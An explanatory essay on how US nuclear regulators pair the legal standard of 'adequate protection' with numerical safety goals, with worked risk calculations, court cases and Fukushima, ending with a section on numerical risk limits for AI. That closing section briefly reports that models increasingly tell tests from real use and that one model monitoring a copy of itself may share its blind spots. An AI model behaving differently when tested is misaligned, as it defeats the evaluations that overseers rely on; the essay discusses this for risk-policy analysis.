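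## "Adequate protection" and numerical safety goals in nuclear power

New York City told employers which number to calculate but set no minimum for it. American nuclear regulators set numerical safety goals but kept them separate from the legal standard. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress let the regulator decide what that means.

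### Why the regulator left the term undefined

In 1954 nobody could have put a number on adequate protection. *Book Review*, a review of a history of reactor safety, explains that the Atomic Energy Commission had no record of nuclear accidents to learn from. The commission imagined the worst that might realistically happen to a reactor and asked designers to prove that the public would be safe even then. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history, reports that there was no method for calculating a reactor's risk until 1975.

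By 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the job, had a method and had published numerical safety goals. It still decided that it was "not necessary to create a generic definition of adequate protection". Instead, it judges whether protection is adequate for each plant at its particular site. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows its regulations provides adequate protection, but it can require more if it learns of an unforeseen hazard. A fixed definition might have made it harder to add such requirements.

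The term also determines when a company can object that a safety measure costs too much, which is how it ended up in court.

### A court suspects deliberate vagueness

In 1985 the NRC issued a new rule on "backfitting", requiring changes to plants that already have a licence. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, had found that people disagreed over what counted as a backfit, and the rule defined it precisely. The NRC would order a backfit only if it made a plant substantially safer and was worth the cost. The rule made an exception for changes needed to ensure adequate protection, but it was unclear what the exception covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC should never consider cost.

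In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed with both sides. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. Adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so plants that meet the standard can usually be made safer, and the NRC may consider cost when deciding whether to require those further improvements.

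The NRC had told the court that it would weigh costs when setting a new standard of adequate protection, but not when enforcing one. It could not have excused a single company from the standard for lack of money, but it could have kept the standard low because of the cost to all companies. The judges called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose. This is an accusation of strategic ambiguity, although the judges had no direct evidence of what the drafters intended.

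The NRC issued a clearer rule the next year, which said that cost would play no part in defining, redefining or enforcing adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again and asked for "objective criteria" to show where adequate protection ends. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule without requiring such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). The NRC had needed no new science to clarify the role of cost, and did so quickly once a court required it. The court did not require a definition of "adequate", so the case doesn't show whether the NRC could have written one.

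There is also a respectable argument for leaving the meaning of "adequate protection" somewhat open. Judge Williams, who agreed with the 1987 result but not all of the reasoning, imagined a severe energy shortage in which a very expensive safety measure would save a few lives but the loss of nuclear power would cause many more deaths. He thought cost should affect what counts as adequate in such a case.

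### How the numbers arrived

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely various reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. Critics attacked its assumptions, calculations and objectivity. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That May the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical safety goals, and the president's commission on the accident later told the NRC to set out its safety philosophy more clearly.

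The advisory committee and the industry's trade association both proposed that a reactor's core should melt or suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Proposed limits on deaths differed much more. The trade association wanted to limit a neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Two engineers at General Atomics offered two policies for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. One would tolerate 100 eventual cancer deaths from such an accident and the other 0.1, and more data on pumps and valves could not have settled which was right.

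The NRC held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, asked for public comments and ran a two-year trial. It adopted its safety goals in 1986 and added supporting targets later.

| What the number limits | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents | Goal, 1986 |
| Risk of fatal cancer from the plant for people within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes | Goal, 1986 |
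| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Supporting benchmark, 1990 |
| Failure of the containment building after core damage | 1 in 10 | Supporting target for some new designs, 1990 |
| A "large release" of radioactive material | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Proposed guideline, 1986 |

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for newer types of reactor expresses the two goals as yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The first figure implies that other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 people a year.

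The percentages gave a measurable meaning to the looser goal that neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk". But the NRC added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Meeting the number is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for a plant to be safe enough by this standard.

The NRC uses its numerical safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, not to decide whether to license or close a particular plant. The agency later described the policy as "not a regulation", though it influenced many decisions. The binding standard in American law is "adequate protection", which has no numerical definition.

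### From failed parts to a yearly risk

Engineers calculate these figures using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would turn each one into a disaster, and multiply the probabilities. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a plant loses outside electricity once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and if both fail, the core overheats. The frequency of core damage is

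0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 a year, or 1 in 50,000

The next step is to ask whether the radioactive material gets out. If the containment building fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, the frequency of a release is

0.00002 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year, or 1 in 500,000

A real assessment repeats this for many different sequences of failures and adds up the results.

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If they share a basement, a flood could disable both. Suppose that whenever outside power fails, there is a 0.2% chance that a single cause has also knocked out both generators. The frequency of core damage becomes approximately

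0.05 × (0.0004 + 0.002) = 0.00012 a year, or 1.2 in 10,000

This is six times the earlier figure and slightly above the NRC's benchmark.

### What the numbers made possible

The example shows why engineers find these calculations useful even if they don't fully trust the total. Adding a third generator in the same basement would reduce the risk by about 16%, while moving one of the existing generators to high ground would reduce it by about 83%. An owner who can afford only one improvement would know to move a generator, which they could not have learned from the "adequate protection" standard.

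The NRC has made similar comparisons on a larger scale. In the Federal Register (1995), it credited risk assessment with helping it write its rule on total loss of power, rank safety problems and decide what inspectors should look at. Under its simple screen for backfits, a change clearly counts as a substantial improvement if it lowers the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more.

Numbers also let people compare designs. In the 1990s, General Electric and the industry's research institute aimed for core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, one-tenth of the benchmark rate. The Commission praised the target but refused to make it a requirement. This was probably wise, because companies would volunteer fewer ambitious targets if each one became mandatory.

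People could also discover that a number was wrong. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without saying how large. (California's law on catastrophic risk, by contrast, gives a number for the harm but not for its probability.) NRC staff spent years trying to define the term. In 1993 they reported that any definition they chose would make the guideline at least hundreds of times stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the Commission let them stop. The industry's research institute later defined a "large early release" by how soon the material escapes and by what route, and the NRC adopted a version of that definition with a limit ten times looser.

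This looks like a clear case of immaturity. The staff had a mandate and several years but could not produce a workable definition. They could show why the effort failed, but only because the guideline included a number.

### What the numbers hide

Thirty years without core damage at 100 reactors would be weak evidence that the industry had met a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At exactly that rate, there is a 74% chance that none of the reactors would suffer core damage in that time. If the true rate were three times as high, the chance would still be 41%.

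The figure also covers only what the analysts included. When the NRC began a trial of its goals in 1983, it left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The advisory committee wanted a target for how well staff run a plant, but nobody developed one. The Commission agreed that good operation was vital but said it could not be quantified in the same way. NRC staff (1998) also pointed out that a yearly average can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as some stages of maintenance. If a plant's risk is ten times its usual level for one week, its yearly average rises by only about 17%.

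A target can also tempt people to adjust the analysis. The plant in the example narrowly misses the benchmark, but it would pass if an analyst put the chance of a shared failure at 0.15% instead of 0.2%, which would lower the total to 0.95 in 10,000. Such failures are so rare that the records might fit either figure. In its first lawsuit, filed in 1985, the Union of Concerned Scientists also complained that the backfit rule encouraged too much reliance on risk assessment, but the court struck down the rule without ruling on that complaint. The NRC's main protection against such adjustments is that it does not use the numbers as licensing standards, so a plant gains less by getting just below the benchmark.

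A target for containment performance can discourage real safety improvements. Suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and its containment would fail in a tenth of those accidents, which just meets the 1-in-10 target. The owner then prevents half of these accidents, all of them ones that the containment would have survived. The plant is safer, because core damage is half as likely and releases are no more likely than before. But the containment would now fail in a fifth of the remaining accidents, so the plant misses the target. The Commission foresaw this kind of problem in 1990 and told its staff not to apply the target in a way that discouraged prevention.

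### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started at all six reactors. About 40 minutes later a tsunami exceeded the site's protection by about 8 metres. According to the NRC's task force on the accident, Units 1 to 5 lost all their alternating-current power, while Unit 6 kept one air-cooled generator, which the operators also used to save Unit 5. Three reactor cores were damaged. Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators would have greatly understated the danger, because one wave disabled nearly all of them.

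Scientific American's *NRC Revisits Old Question* reports that the task force found no imminent risk from American plants and made a dozen major recommendations, including stronger defences against floods and earthquakes. If the plants were already safe enough, the NRC might have had to show that each change was worth its cost. The task force instead proposed redefining adequate protection, which would make cost irrelevant under the 1987 ruling. This was a good use of a vague term, because the NRC could respond to what it had learned without waiting for Congress.

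The accident also drew attention to land contamination, which the safety goals had never covered. Japan evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant, but the American goals limit only the risk of death, so a plant could meet them and still make a whole district uninhabitable. In 2000, NRC staff had considered a goal for land contamination and advised against it because they could not predict contamination well enough. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore broader changes, but in 2013 the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance and left the 1986 goals unchanged.

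### The changes ordered in 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set deadlines for decisions on new reactors. He also told the agency to reconsider the rule that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" and to consider fixed limits instead. A fixed limit is more precise but may be weaker, since the existing rule can require a plant to keep reducing doses that are already below the limit.

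The order also challenged the assumption that even a very small dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If the NRC dropped that assumption, its estimates of cancer deaths from an accident would fall, and it would be easier for a plant to meet the 1986 cancer goal without changing anything.

An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, so plants must still provide adequate protection. But the freedom that allowed the Fukushima task force to propose a higher standard could also allow different commissioners to accept a lower one. They would have to defend the lower standard on safety grounds, because the 1987 ruling bars them from citing cost.

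### Numerical limits for AI

Some researchers want AI developers to adopt numerical limits on risk, which company safety frameworks generally lack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative, even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. It finds that companies' thresholds for hacking often rest on narrow scenarios or test scores with little connection to real attacks. One of the most numerical, from the company Magic, depends on whether a student-level attacker with three months and $1 million would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

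Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes with a probability attached to each link. They apply the method to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. To take a simple case with invented numbers, suppose people fall for 10% of convincing messages and 2% of clumsy ones. If AI raises the share of convincing messages from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from

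0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

Analysts can add more links, such as the number of messages sent and the quality of spam filters, and revise the figures as evidence comes in. Somebody still has to decide how much extra fraud is intolerable, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single definitive threshold.

The main objection is that AI lacks most of what made nuclear risk assessment possible. Engineers can use the records of many similar pumps to estimate how often one will fail. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and developers replace it within months. The threats also change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in early 2025. By November of that year, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried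 out 80–90% of the tactical work. Probabilities based on the earlier case would have been out of date before the end of the year.

Tests of AI are also less trustworthy than tests of machinery, which doesn't behave differently when inspected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Safeguards may also fail together, like generators in the same basement. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may have the same blind spot, and multiplying their failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is.

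The risk of deliberate misuse is even harder to quantify. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it could not measure the risk, yet criminals and terrorists are central to most AI companies' thresholds for weapons and hacking. An attacker who fails can try another method, so there may be no stable failure rate to estimate.

These objections are much stronger for catastrophes than for phishing. Phishing is so common that analysts can count incidents and check a forecast within months. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics, so analysts can't yet reliably tell whether a model meets a numerical limit for them. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence.

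A limit may be worth stating even if nobody can measure it precisely. The NRC adopted its goals while its advisers were warning of large uncertainties, and it used them to guide judgement, not replace it. But the companies it regulated also had their own strong reason to avoid accidents. Starr argued in 1981 that a meltdown would ruin the owner's investment, so owners might want more safety than the public demanded. He thought the NRC should concentrate on features such as containment, which protect the neighbours but not the plant. Much of AI safety similarly protects other people but not the owner's investment. A model that helps someone make a weapon is undamaged, and its owner can go on selling it.
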